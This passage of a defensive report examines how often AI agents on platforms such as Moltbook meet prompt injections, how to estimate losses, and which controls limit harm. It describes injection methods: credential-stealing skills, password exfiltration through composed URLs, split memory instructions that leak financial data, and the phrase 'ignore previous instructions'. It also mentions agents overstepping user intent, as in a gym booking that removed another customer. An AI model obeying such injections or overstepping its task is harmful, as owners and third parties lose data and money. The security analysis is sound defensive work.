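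The busiest actors in these cases had different goals. The account that uploaded 354 skills to ClawHub wanted passwords and cryptocurrency. The account behind the largest Moltbook flood wanted karma, and many of the website operators wanted AI companies to leave their pages alone. The remedies also differ. ClawHub could remove most of its malicious skills within days by acting against a handful of accounts, but no one else can remove instructions that website owners put on their own sites.

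### From a share to a chance of exposure

The formula for repeated attacks also gives an agent's chance of exposure. If a proportion *p* of items is malicious and an agent reads *n* items picked at random, the chance of reading at least one malicious item is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

One fetch of Moltbook's newest posts returns 15 posts. At 10a Labs' malicious share of 1.48%, an agent that reads them has about a 20% chance of encountering at least one malicious post. After 100 posts, the chance is about 78%. On the open web, at 8 injected pages per million, an agent that reads 1,000 pages has only about a 0.8% chance of encountering an injected page. The chance reaches 50% after 47 Moltbook posts, compared with about 86,000 web pages.

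These results assume that an agent reads posts at random, which few agents do. In Jiang and colleagues' data, economic posts were 9% of the total but about 40% of the malicious ones, so 6.4% of economic posts were malicious, compared with 0.9% of all other posts. An agent that read 15 posts while looking for trading tips would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one malicious post, compared with about 13% for an agent that avoided economic posts.

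The formula also assumes that items are independent, and posts that arrive in bursts are not. In the extreme case, where bursts were so dense that every fetch of 15 posts was either entirely malicious or entirely clean, the chance of exposure in one fetch would be 1.48% instead of 20%. The agent would still read the same number of malicious posts over time, an average of 0.22 per fetch, but they would come 15 at a time. Real traffic lies somewhere between this extreme and full independence. A burst also usually repeats one text, and an agent that ignored the first copy will probably ignore the others, so 15 copies give the attacker much less than 15 separate chances.

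Ranking can raise or lower an agent's chance of reading a malicious post. An agent that fetches Moltbook's ten "Hot" posts on ten visits reads 100 items, but only ten different posts if the list has not changed. If those ten were a random selection, the chance that at least one was malicious would be 14%, not the 78% for 100 different posts. But once an attacker gets one post onto the list, every agent that fetches the list is exposed on every visit, whatever the malicious share on the rest of the forum.

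Attention varies by subject too. *When Agents Talk* reports that posts with more than 50 comments averaged 337 comments on trading strategies and signals, 780 on long-term memory and 10,149 on authenticity in online spaces. Comments are a weak measure of readers on this forum, but that alone is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. 10a Labs warns that a hostile post written in the reflective style agents favour may reach more of them than an ordinary scam.

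On the web, agents read several pages of the same site, so an agent that reads 1,000 pages may visit only 50 hosts. If it picked the hosts at random, its chance of landing on one of the 285 affected hosts would be about 0.06%, compared with the 0.8% from the page count. But on an affected host, it might find the same line on many pages.

### From exposure to expected loss

A chance of exposure is still not a cost. The simplest estimate of the cost multiplies four numbers:

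expected loss = items read × malicious share × compliance rate × average loss

Two hypothetical platforms illustrate how little the share of malicious activity can matter to safety. One is a forum for hobbyists' agents, full of crude scams. The other is a message board for bookkeepers' agents, where hostile posts are rare but their writers know bookkeeping and ask for access to clients' accounts.

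| | Hobby forum | Bookkeepers' board |
|---|---|---|
| Items an agent reads per day | 100 | 20 |
| Malicious share | 5% | 0.5% |
| Compliance rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average loss per successful attack | $20 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $0.10 | $6 |

The malicious share on the bookkeepers' board is a tenth of the hobby forum's, but an agent's owner loses 60 times as much to attacks there. Successful attacks are also less frequent on the bookkeepers' board, at one per agent every 500 days, compared with one every 200 days on the hobby forum. Someone who counted hostile posts, or even successful attacks, would therefore recommend the wrong platform.

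The last factor has to be the average over attacks that succeed, not over all attempted attacks. Suppose half of a platform's malicious posts ask for upvotes, cost the victim nothing and work 3.9% of the time, while the other half try to empty a $6,000 wallet and work 0.1% of the time. The average compliance rate is 2% and the average sum at stake is $3,000. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $60 for each malicious post an agent reads, but the true figure is $3, because nearly all the successful attacks only gain upvotes. If agents were instead more likely to fall for the expensive attacks, the same calculation would underestimate the loss.

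The formula leaves out the extra losses that occur when hostile content passes from agent to agent. It also leaves out losses from failures such as Moltbook's open database, where the damage does not depend on the number of items read.

### When a few losses outweigh the rest

An expected loss is useful only if someone can estimate the average loss, and research on cyber incidents suggests this may be very hard. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that the mean loss in its database was around 160 times the median, the loss that half of the incidents stay below. Fewer than one incident in ten was as costly as the mean.

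An average estimated from a few incidents will therefore usually be too low. With ten incidents picked at random from such a distribution, there is at least a 35% chance that all ten cost less than the true average. A firm that suffered those ten would think incidents are cheap until it had an expensive one.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In a common model of it, the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to

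*x*^(−*α*)

for large *x*. If *α* is 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. If *α* is 1, they are only ten times as rare, and the increase in size exactly makes up for the fall in frequency. When *α* is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. A sample still has an average, but that average doesn't settle as the data grow, because sooner or later a new loss arrives that is big enough to push it up again.

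In the same database, 5% of losses were above $10 million, 1.4% above $100 million and 0.17% above $1 billion. Losses above $100 million were 3.6 times as rare as those above $10 million, and losses above $1 billion were 8.2 times as rare as those above $100 million. As a rough check, these ratios correspond to *α* values of about 0.55 and 0.92, both below 1. The losses above $1 billion alone add at least $1.7 million to the average loss.

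*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reached a similar result with the Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate *α* from the largest observations. For losses between 2008 and 2020, the estimates generally implied an infinite mean across business sectors and kinds of risk. This threatens the basis of insurance, since an insurer can't set a premium for a loss with no finite average.

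Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) disagree in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*. They analysed complaints filed with the Gendarmerie nationale, one of France's two national police forces, using a method that fits ordinary and extreme losses together. They found heavy tails but a finite expected loss. The difference in data may explain much of the disagreement. A police force probably hears from many individuals and small firms, which can lose no more than they own, whereas only a very large victim can lose a billion dollars. The steepening between the two steps above may also be a sign that the tail eventually thins out, which it must because even the largest company's losses are limited to what it has. The dispute makes little practical difference to a firm with only a few dozen incidents on record, because it could not reliably estimate even a finite mean from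 so few.

None of these studies covers AI agents. Agents' losses could easily follow the same pattern, since one successful attack may gain only an upvote, while another gains access to a wallet or a company's network. The size of the largest losses depends mostly on what the agent can reach. An agent cannot lose a million dollars through an account holding $500, whatever share of the content it reads is malicious.

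*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* reports that a few categories of risk accounted for most of the incidents, while extreme losses occurred in various categories and business sectors. The most frequent kind of attack is therefore not a reliable guide to where the worst loss will come from.

### What a clean record proves

Many owners will have no losses to average because their agent has run for weeks without trouble. They are right to treat this as evidence that it is safe, and the strength of that evidence is easy to calculate.

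If an agent suffers a successful attack in a proportion *q* of its sessions, the chance of no success in *n* sessions is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is, by the usual convention, the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *q*, the left side is close to e^(−*nq*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *q* is about 3/*n*. With no events in *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

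After 1,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks is 0.3%. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every 30 minutes runs 48 sessions a day and reaches 1,000 in about three weeks. At a rate of 0.3%, about one attack a week would succeed. Three weeks without a successful attack therefore can't rule out a rate of one a week. The same agent would have to run for three years without a successful attack to bring the bound down to one a year.

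Running more agents lowers the bound per session sooner, but not the number of attacks it allows over the period observed. A company with 1,000 such agents completes 48,000 sessions in a day, and one day without a successful attack gives an upper bound of about 0.006% per session. Across the company, that still allows about three successful attacks a day. The same is true of any period without a successful attack, however many sessions it contains: about three could still be expected in a similar period.

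This bound holds only under three conditions. First, someone must notice the successful attacks. If owners discover only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Owners can miss an attack because a stolen key often leaves no trace on the machine it came from.

Second, the past sessions must resemble future ones. A user who installed one of the copied skills on Skills.sh before the attackers added hostile instructions could have had an excellent safety record with it. Attackers also change their methods once they learn which ones fail.

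Third, a session tests the agent's resistance only if it contains an attack. If an agent reads 15 Moltbook posts per session and each session has a 20% chance of including a malicious one, about 200 of its 1,000 sessions are tests. The bound on its compliance rate in those sessions is then 1.5%, five times the bound for all sessions. A web agent that reads ten pages per session covers 10,000 pages in 1,000 sessions. At 8 injected pages per million, it has a 92% chance of never encountering an injection, so its clean record is almost no evidence of how the model would respond to one.

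### Counting views on Facebook and YouTube

Large platforms for human users have for years published the share of views that go to harmful content. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated percentage of content views that are of content that breaks its rules. Its staff label the content shown in a sample of views, sometimes with two people labeling the same item and a third resolving disagreements. For YouTube, Google's *Transparency Report* gives the violative view rate, which is the proportion of video views that go to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam.

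Facebook (2019) justified this approach by arguing that content does harm when people see it. A post may go viral or sit unread for years, so counting posts gives both the wrong weight. Facebook compared the prevalence metric to an air-quality station, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

Malicious posts' share of views can be much lower or higher than their share of posts. In a hypothetical forum, 15 of 1,000 posts are malicious, or 1.5%. If each malicious post gets 10 views and every other post gets 200, malicious posts receive 0.08% of views. If one of the 15 instead reaches a list of popular posts and gets 20,000 views, their share of views rises to 9%.

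Only Moltbook's operator could make this calculation for the forum, but the result can be guessed from comment counts. Posts in 10a Labs' malicious clusters had about half as many comments as the early average that Chen and colleagues reported, so weighting by comments would lower the malicious share from 1.48% to roughly 0.75%. This guess has all the weaknesses of comment counts.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures for Facebook and Instagram, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives an earlier figure. Google's series runs to the end of 2024.

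| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (end of 2024); 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Rule-breaking videos except spam, YouTube | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

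These rates are mostly far below the Moltbook shares, but the comparison makes Moltbook look worse than it should. The companies measure what people still see after moderation, while the researchers studying Moltbook counted what was posted. Google also puts spam in the same enforcement category as deceptive practices and scams, which make up much of what 10a Labs calls malicious. A violative view rate for Moltbook that left out everything resembling spam might be fairly low.

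The series are most useful for following one platform over time. YouTube's rate fell to about an eighth of its 2017 level, mostly in the first year. Violent and graphic content's share of Facebook views has more than tripled since the end of 2024. Engadget reports that Meta attributed the first part of that rise to more sharing of such content and to its attempts to make fewer enforcement mistakes. Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events.

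Even within one series, a change in the measurement can look like a change on the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase", from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because of new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta added that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. The fall in nudity on Facebook comes from the next report. Meta credits the language models it uses for enforcement, and it may be right, but its measurement tools changed in the same period. On YouTube, the violative view rate rose slightly in early 2025 because of stricter rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, as videos that had been within the rules now broke them.

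Rare violations are hard to measure even for companies of this size. When its samples contain too few cases, Meta publishes only an upper limit with 95% confidence, and warns that a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in that limit may not be meaningful. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, which by the 3/*n* rule would require a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no cases. Narrowing an estimate to 0.20–0.21%, as Meta does for violent content, would require a simple random sample of roughly a million views or more. For some violations, Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects to find them.

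### Who is behind the average

Weighting by views solves the problem of unread posts, but it doesn't account for differences in severity. Meta says its metric is based on the assumption that impact is proportional to views. A murder threat that one person reads therefore counts for less than a mildly graphic photograph that fifty people scroll past.

The best illustration of this is a June 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. The Center analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and the six months after Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, targeted expressions of hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000,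 and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta's spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, and that the company could not address the report's claims because it had not received the report before publication. Both sides can be right, because the three increases add up to about 53,000 comments, while Meta says Facebook and Instagram carry hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter. One hundredth of a percentage point of 100 billion is 10 million, so abuse of these 100 people could have grown a hundred times as much without changing a figure that Meta rounds to hundredths. Prevalence is a share of views, not of pieces of content, but the difference in scale is too large for that to matter much. Meta's definition of a view also lists posts, photos and videos but not comments, and the Center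 counted only comments.

The Center's numbers are also limited because they are counts, and the published total of eight million comments isn't divided into those made before and after the change. If lawmakers received twice as many comments of every kind once a new administration took office, the share of threats would have doubled rather than quadrupled. The Center blames the new policy, and the timing fits, but a heated political year would also have raised the numbers. The count, rather than the share, matters to a lawmaker reading the threats.

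Meta partly answers the complaint about severity by publishing separate figures for nudity, violence and other violations, so readers can see which kind is growing. YouTube publishes a single rate, in which a view of a gambling video counts the same as a view of a terrorist recruitment film. In 2021, Firstpost reported that a YouTube director had called the rate "a very, very low number" and said the company wanted it lower still. AdExchanger (2021) noted that YouTube had not disclosed how many views the rate represented. At the latest rate, about 850,000 of every billion views are of videos that break the rules. Meta acknowledges that, on its own metric too, a small prevalence can correspond to a large impact when the total is so large.

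Neither company's answer addresses who is harmed. Lee, reporting for the Associated Press on a New Mexico jury that found Meta's platforms harmful to children, writes that prosecutors accused Meta of failing to disclose, among other things, what it knew about the prevalence of content about teen suicide. Even an accurate average over all views would be a poor answer to that charge, because most of those views belong to adults. The comparison with air quality has the same weakness, since a family living beside a motorway learns very little about its own exposure from a national average for nitrogen dioxide.

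The agents comparable to the 100 lawmakers are the small group whose owners have given them wallets, client files or a company's passwords. A platform-wide share, whether by posts or by views, averages them together with thousands of agents that have nothing to steal.

### When the share is the right measure

A harmful share, or prevalence, is most useful for judging whether a platform's operator is doing its job. Facebook (2021) gave a good reason to prefer it to the alternatives, which is that it gives an idea of how much harmful content the company's systems missed. The proportion of removed hate speech that those systems had found first does not, although it had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. Regular figures can also embarrass the company that publishes them, as the tripling of violent content on Facebook shows, and an operator that has published a number every quarter will find it awkward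 to stop. No agent platform publishes anything similar. The counts of harm on Moltbook end in March, come from outsiders and use incompatible methods, so nobody can tell whether the forum has become safer under Meta.

*When Agents Talk* uses the share differently, to warn that exposure is routine. A strength of this warning is that it doesn't depend on an exact percentage. If two-thirds of the posts that 10a Labs labelled malicious were really innocent, the malicious share would be about 0.5%. An agent reading 100 random posts a day would still have a 39% chance of reading at least one malicious post in a day and a 97% chance in a week. Bursts of malicious posts and the way posts are ranked would change the timing, but an owner would be unwise to assume an agent will never read one.

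The objection to both uses is that an attacker may need to succeed only once. Khodayari and colleagues point out that customer-support agents often sit close to internal systems and customers' data, so even rare injections there can have serious consequences. Any one of the 13 attempts at data theft in their collection could, if it reached an agent with that kind of access, do more damage than thousands of demands for random numbers. Attackers also choose their targets. Someone who wants a particular company's files will write for that company's agent, and the attempt will be one item among millions. *The Moltbook Files* makes a related point about leaked keys and wallet phrases, calling for "a relocation rather than an escalation of concern", away from the average post and towards the rare one that gives something valuable away.

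The objection is convincing for the owner of an agent with valuable access, because learning Moltbook's exact malicious share would remove only the smallest of the three uncertainties in the expected-loss formula. Careful and less careful counts of that share differ by a factor of about five. The compliance rates in the table above differ by a factor of about 200, and the mean loss in the cyber-loss data was 160 times the median.

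A random Moltbook post was about 1,800 times as likely to be malicious as a random web page was to contain an injection, and most of the injections were not attempts at theft. No plausible error in either count could explain a difference that large. An owner can reasonably rely on this comparison when deciding whether an agent needs to read the forum, but whether the agent should also hold a password depends on what the password gives access to.

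## What deployers should do when exposure is routine

A deployer can keep an agent off open platforms, let it read them without acting, or let it read and act within limits. An agent that reads Moltbook every day will read malicious posts, so the choice depends mostly on what the agent could do if one of them fooled it.

### Stay away, read only, or take part

Many deployers lose nothing by staying off open agent platforms. An assistant that manages a dentist's appointments, for example, doesn't need a forum for agents. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) goes further and suggests that most organisations may be right not to run OpenClaw at all, because it amounts to untrusted code with lasting credentials. The *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, concludes instead that people should use such agents within clear limits rather than avoid them.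 In practice the two positions are close, since both tell people to keep OpenClaw off their everyday computers.

Staying off Moltbook doesn't keep out hostile web pages and emails, however.

A read-only agent suits jobs such as collecting bug reports or tracking opinions of a product. It needs no valuable accounts, so a hostile post can do little more than spoil a summary. But a truly read-only agent is harder to build than it sounds. If the agent can open any web address, an attacker can tell it to open one on the attacker's server with a password added to the end, and the server will record the password. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary travel assistant that avoids this by opening only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed.

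Some agents have to act, because their job is to publish, buy or negotiate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. It describes two designs. One gives the agent few tools, narrow goals and fixed procedures. The other gives it broad powers and relies on shared registries and reputation systems to establish whom it is dealing with. The narrow design is the better choice for now, because those registries and reputation systems are still largely immature.

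The strictest official advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also explain how to approve high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some deployers to use agents for riskier tasks.

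### The permissions that decide

Meta's rule offers a quick test. Until researchers find a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its last property is broader because it also covers deleting files and making payments, which can hurt an owner without any data leaving the computer.

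Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the whole inbox. A developer can stop this by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, running it without real private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Trusting senders is probably the weakest of these defences, because an attacker can write from a friend's hijacked account. In Lia and Dipta's tests, agents obeyed out-of-place requests from real contacts in 46% of the runs where they read the requests.

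An agent that posts on Moltbook has the first and third properties, so under this rule it shouldn't have access to its owner's email. Meta's own agent, Muse, shops and answers email, so it has all three.

Meta treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start, which leaves a gap in the rule for agents like OpenClaw that carry memory between sessions. IMDA gives an example in which an attacker plants two instructions at different times. One tells the agent to gather the data for financial reports in one place, and the other tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they leak the financial data. An agent that reads Moltbook in the morning and handles invoices in the afternoon needs a separate memory for each session.

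David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), favours a stricter test in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. While an agent processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger on Moltbook isn't allowed to read a bookkeeper's inbox, so an agent shouldn't be allowed to either while it is reading the stranger's post. David C takes the idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

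Taken literally, David C's test forbids a combination that Meta allows, where an agent sees untrusted text and private data but can't send anything. The test is safer because a block on sending may have holes, like the one with web addresses. But it would also stop an email assistant from checking a stranger's message against older mail, which is much of the reason for having one.

### What each measure acts on

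Deployers can't control what strangers publish, so all their measures act on the later stages between a hostile item and a loss.

| Measure | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering what the agent reads | Exposure | Removes some hostile text before the model sees it |
| Reviewed and pinned skills | Exposure | Keeps out unknown add-ons and unreviewed changes |
| Separating the reader from the actor | Between compliance and loss | Leaves a fooled reader without harmful tools |
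| Human approval | Between compliance and loss | Stops a harmful action before it takes effect |
| Least privilege | Loss | Limits what a fooled agent can reach |
| Isolated machine, throwaway credentials | Loss | Keeps the owner's own files and accounts out of reach |
| Logs of what the agent read and did | After compliance | Help the owner notice an attack and trace it |
| Plan for revoking access | Loss | Shortens the time a thief can use stolen access |

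### Filters and false alarms

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the layers of defence that protect the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office apps. Fixed rules clean up web addresses, restrict which tools the assistant can use one after another, and require the user to confirm some actions. Classifiers and language models scan for hostile text, and Google also trains Gemini to ignore instructions it finds in documents. When someone discovers a new attack, Google generates variants of it, retrains its filters, and runs simulated attacks with a defence switched on and then off. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each layer contributes, but any deployer can run the same on-off test.

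David C trusts filters less and would put more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do. A list of forbidden phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Google blocks known patterns, but as a quick fix while it updates defences that take longer to change. The Zenity field test supports David C's warning, because a phrase list would have caught mainly the crude injections that agents usually ignored anyway.

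A better filter still raises false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign items. With *p* for the malicious share, *s* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, as before, the proportion of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

By 10a Labs' figure of 1.48%, 148 of every 10,000 Moltbook posts are malicious. The filter catches about 141 of them and flags about 99 harmless posts, so 59% of its alarms are real. On the open web, about 8 pages in a million contain an injection. In a million pages, the same filter would catch seven or eight of those and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be real.

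A deployer can soundly use the base rate this way to decide how to treat an alarm, as long as the agent reads roughly the mix of items that the researchers counted. If an agent read 1,000 web pages a day, the filter would raise ten false alarms daily and a real one about every four months, and anyone asked to review them would soon stop looking. For half of the web alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one clean page in 130,000.

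Software should therefore respond to an alarm automatically, in a way that does little harm when the alarm is false. On Moltbook it can discard the post, which loses one harmless post in a hundred. Manik and Wang's word list, used as a filter, would discard 18% of all posts. On the web, the flagged page may be the one the user asked for, so the software could let the agent read it but take away its tools until the session ends.

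The 95% figure is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. Anthropic's coding tests showed that an attacker who adapts can still get past a defence that stops most attempts.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends separate roles for agents, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". Only the reader sees strangers' text, and only the actuator has valuable accounts or tools. Reid and colleagues add that agents should hand work over in a fixed format that ordinary software can check. For a forum, the reader might return a post's number, a topic from a list of ten, and a score from 1 to 5. If the format includes a free-text summary, the summary can carry a hostile instruction to the actuator. In *AgentWorm*, hostile content survived 74% of the steps at which an agent reworded it.

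Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An assistant that drafts replies has to read one mailbox and save drafts, but it doesn't have to send or delete mail or change forwarding rules. David C judges the danger by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk of broad access with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because the agent had permission to do these things.

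Isolation keeps the owner's files out of the agent's reach. Microsoft recommends running the agent on a separate computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), with dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data. IMDA warns that virtual machines and containers may not be enough on their own, because containers share the core of the host's operating system and a program can break out. That reason applies less to virtual machines, which normally run their own operating system. In interim advice from August 2026, the NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in whatever confines them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

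IMDA is stricter than Microsoft about credentials. Microsoft would give the agent its own keys and change them regularly. IMDA would keep even those keys from the agent, which sends each request with a placeholder. A separate program, called a proxy, replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves. If a post tricks the agent into publishing its key, the agent reveals only the placeholder, which is useless to an attacker. The attacker can still get the agent to make harmful requests through the proxy.

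The two also differ on network access. Microsoft advises limiting the agent to known destinations, while IMDA wants the proxy to inspect the requests as well. A deployer who lets an agent post on Moltbook has to allow the forum as a destination, so limiting destinations would not stop the agent from leaking a client's details in a post.

Deployers should review each skill before installing it and again before each update. Pinning a skill means keeping the reviewed version until someone has checked the next one. Pinning would have protected people who installed the copied skills on Skills.sh before the attackers added hostile instructions. Pinning Moltbook's own skill is not enough, because the skill has the agent fetch a fresh file of instructions from the site. The deployer also has to save a reviewed copy of that file and make the agent use the copy.

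Deployers should keep OpenClaw itself up to date. According to IMDA, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it by late April 2026, more than ten of them critical.

### Approval for actions that can't be undone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) indicates where human approval could help most. Researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and had Claude classify each call from its context. Claude judged 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

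At that rate, one action in 125 would need approval. The owner of an agent that takes 500 actions a day would review four of them instead of all 500.

Most deployers' share of irreversible actions will probably differ from 0.8%. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo an edit, and each step of a long task was counted separately. An assistant that mainly sends email would have a far higher share. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. All three figures describe actions in general, so they don't show how often a person checked the irreversible ones.

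Requiring people to approve every action fails partly because they stop doing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission at each step by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Those who keep approving see thousands of harmless requests for each harmful one and get used to clicking yes. Meta lists blind confirmation as one way its rule can fail. Agents can also act faster than people can review. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC raised this problem in May.

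Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that these users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and it opposes rules that would require approval of every action. Its argument is convincing for programming, where a person can inspect the result and reverse it. But stepping in works badly for email, because nobody can stop a message the agent has already sent. Anthropic also sells agents, which are more attractive to customers when they stop for approval less often.

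Software can approve some actions in place of a person. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Anthropic's automatic approver for Claude Code wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Those actions weren't attacks, so the miss rate against a determined attacker could be quite different. A 17% miss rate is too high for payments, and Anthropic says the feature doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

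A deployer should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. IMDA's examples are financial transactions, running code on live systems, deleting critical data, and writing to outsiders on an organisation's behalf. Installing a skill and changing the agent's permissions or scheduled tasks should also need approval, because they can give an attacker lasting control. Software separate from the agent should enforce these rules. Instructing the agent to ask first is weaker, because the instruction can drop out of the agent's context or an attacker can override it. The person approving a message must see the actual recipient and full text, because a manipulated agent may describe them wrongly.

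Some irreversible actions look trivial. An AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, and also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed this to a mismatch between the task and the user's intention, not to a hostile post. It recommends that a person review an agent's actions, particularly those that affect other people or their services.

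### Logs and a plan for revoking access

Logs should record what an agent read as well as what it did. If someone reports a hostile post a week later, the owner can check whether the agent fetched it and what it did next. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart, so IMDA advises moving them. The agent shouldn't be able to edit them either, because an attacker who controls it would want to erase the evidence. David C suggests watching for failed actions in particular, since attackers often need several tries to succeed.

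The owner also needs a shutdown method that the agent can't disable. The NCSC's August advice includes cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the language model. The owner should then cancel every key and login the agent could use, which is much quicker with a list prepared in advance. A restart isn't enough, because a planted instruction can survive in the agent's memory or its scheduled tasks. Microsoft treats rebuilding the whole machine as routine maintenance and advises keeping backups. A backup made after the attack may restore the planted instruction, so the owner should use one from before the agent read the hostile post.

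A stolen seed phrase has no such remedy, so an agent that reads strangers' text should never have one.

### A bookkeeper's assistant on Moltbook

Suppose a bookkeeper runs OpenClaw on her work laptop. The assistant reads and sends her email, and twice an hour it fetches the 15 newest posts from Moltbook, or 720 a day. If the share of malicious posts matches 10a Labs' figure, about 11 of those are malicious. If the assistant obeys one malicious post in 1,000, which is in line with the lowest success rates reported for single attempts, an attack succeeds about every three months. The attacker can then read her clients' documents and write to the clients in her name. This example assumes an average loss of $3,000 per successful attack.

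She could add the filter from the earlier calculation, which would remove all but about one malicious post every two days. She could also split the assistant in two, so that the part that reads Moltbook runs on an old, empty laptop with no access to her email. The only valuable credential on that laptop would be a language model key capped at $20 a month, so a successful attack would cost her at most about $20.

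| Setup | Malicious posts read per day | Successful attacks | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | One in 3 months | $3,000 | $11,700 |
| Filter only | 0.5 | One in 5 years | $3,000 | $580 |
| Split only | 10.7 | One in 3 months | $20 | $78 |
| Filter and split | 0.5 | One in 5 years | $20 | $4 |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the comparison between the measures is robust. If attackers reworded their posts so that the filter caught only half of them, the yearly loss with the filter alone would rise to about $5,800. With the split alone, it would stay at $78, because the split doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Even if the reader obeyed every malicious post, the spending cap would limit the loss to $240 a year.

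Reading less often would also help, and it is free. An agent that fetched posts once a day instead of 48 times would see 1/48 as many malicious posts, a larger reduction than the filter provides.

The reader sends the bookkeeper a daily list of post numbers and topics, and she opens the interesting ones herself. Nothing goes to the email assistant. A proxy blocks every request to Moltbook except fetching posts, so a hostile post can't make the reader spread scams to other people's agents. She can still fall for a hostile post, for example by pasting a command into her Terminal as ClawHavoc's instructions told people to.

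The email assistant remains the more dangerous half, since any stranger can write to it. It can't browse the web, and without her approval it can send only routine replies to existing clients. She approves every attachment and every message to a new address, because a hostile email could otherwise make the assistant send one client's accounts to another. This is close to the version of Meta's email assistant that reads everything but has limits on sending. If she finds herself approving 50 messages a day without reading them, she should narrow the assistant's job.

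### What to ask a platform to publish

The bookkeeper has to borrow her malicious share from a count of posts made in early 2026, because Moltbook publishes nothing better. Deployers should ask Moltbook, ClawHub and similar platforms for:

- the proportion of agents' views or installs that go to malicious items, with separate figures for credential theft, fraud and vote manipulation
- the definitions behind those figures, and error rates from hand-checked samples that include items the classifier passed as benign
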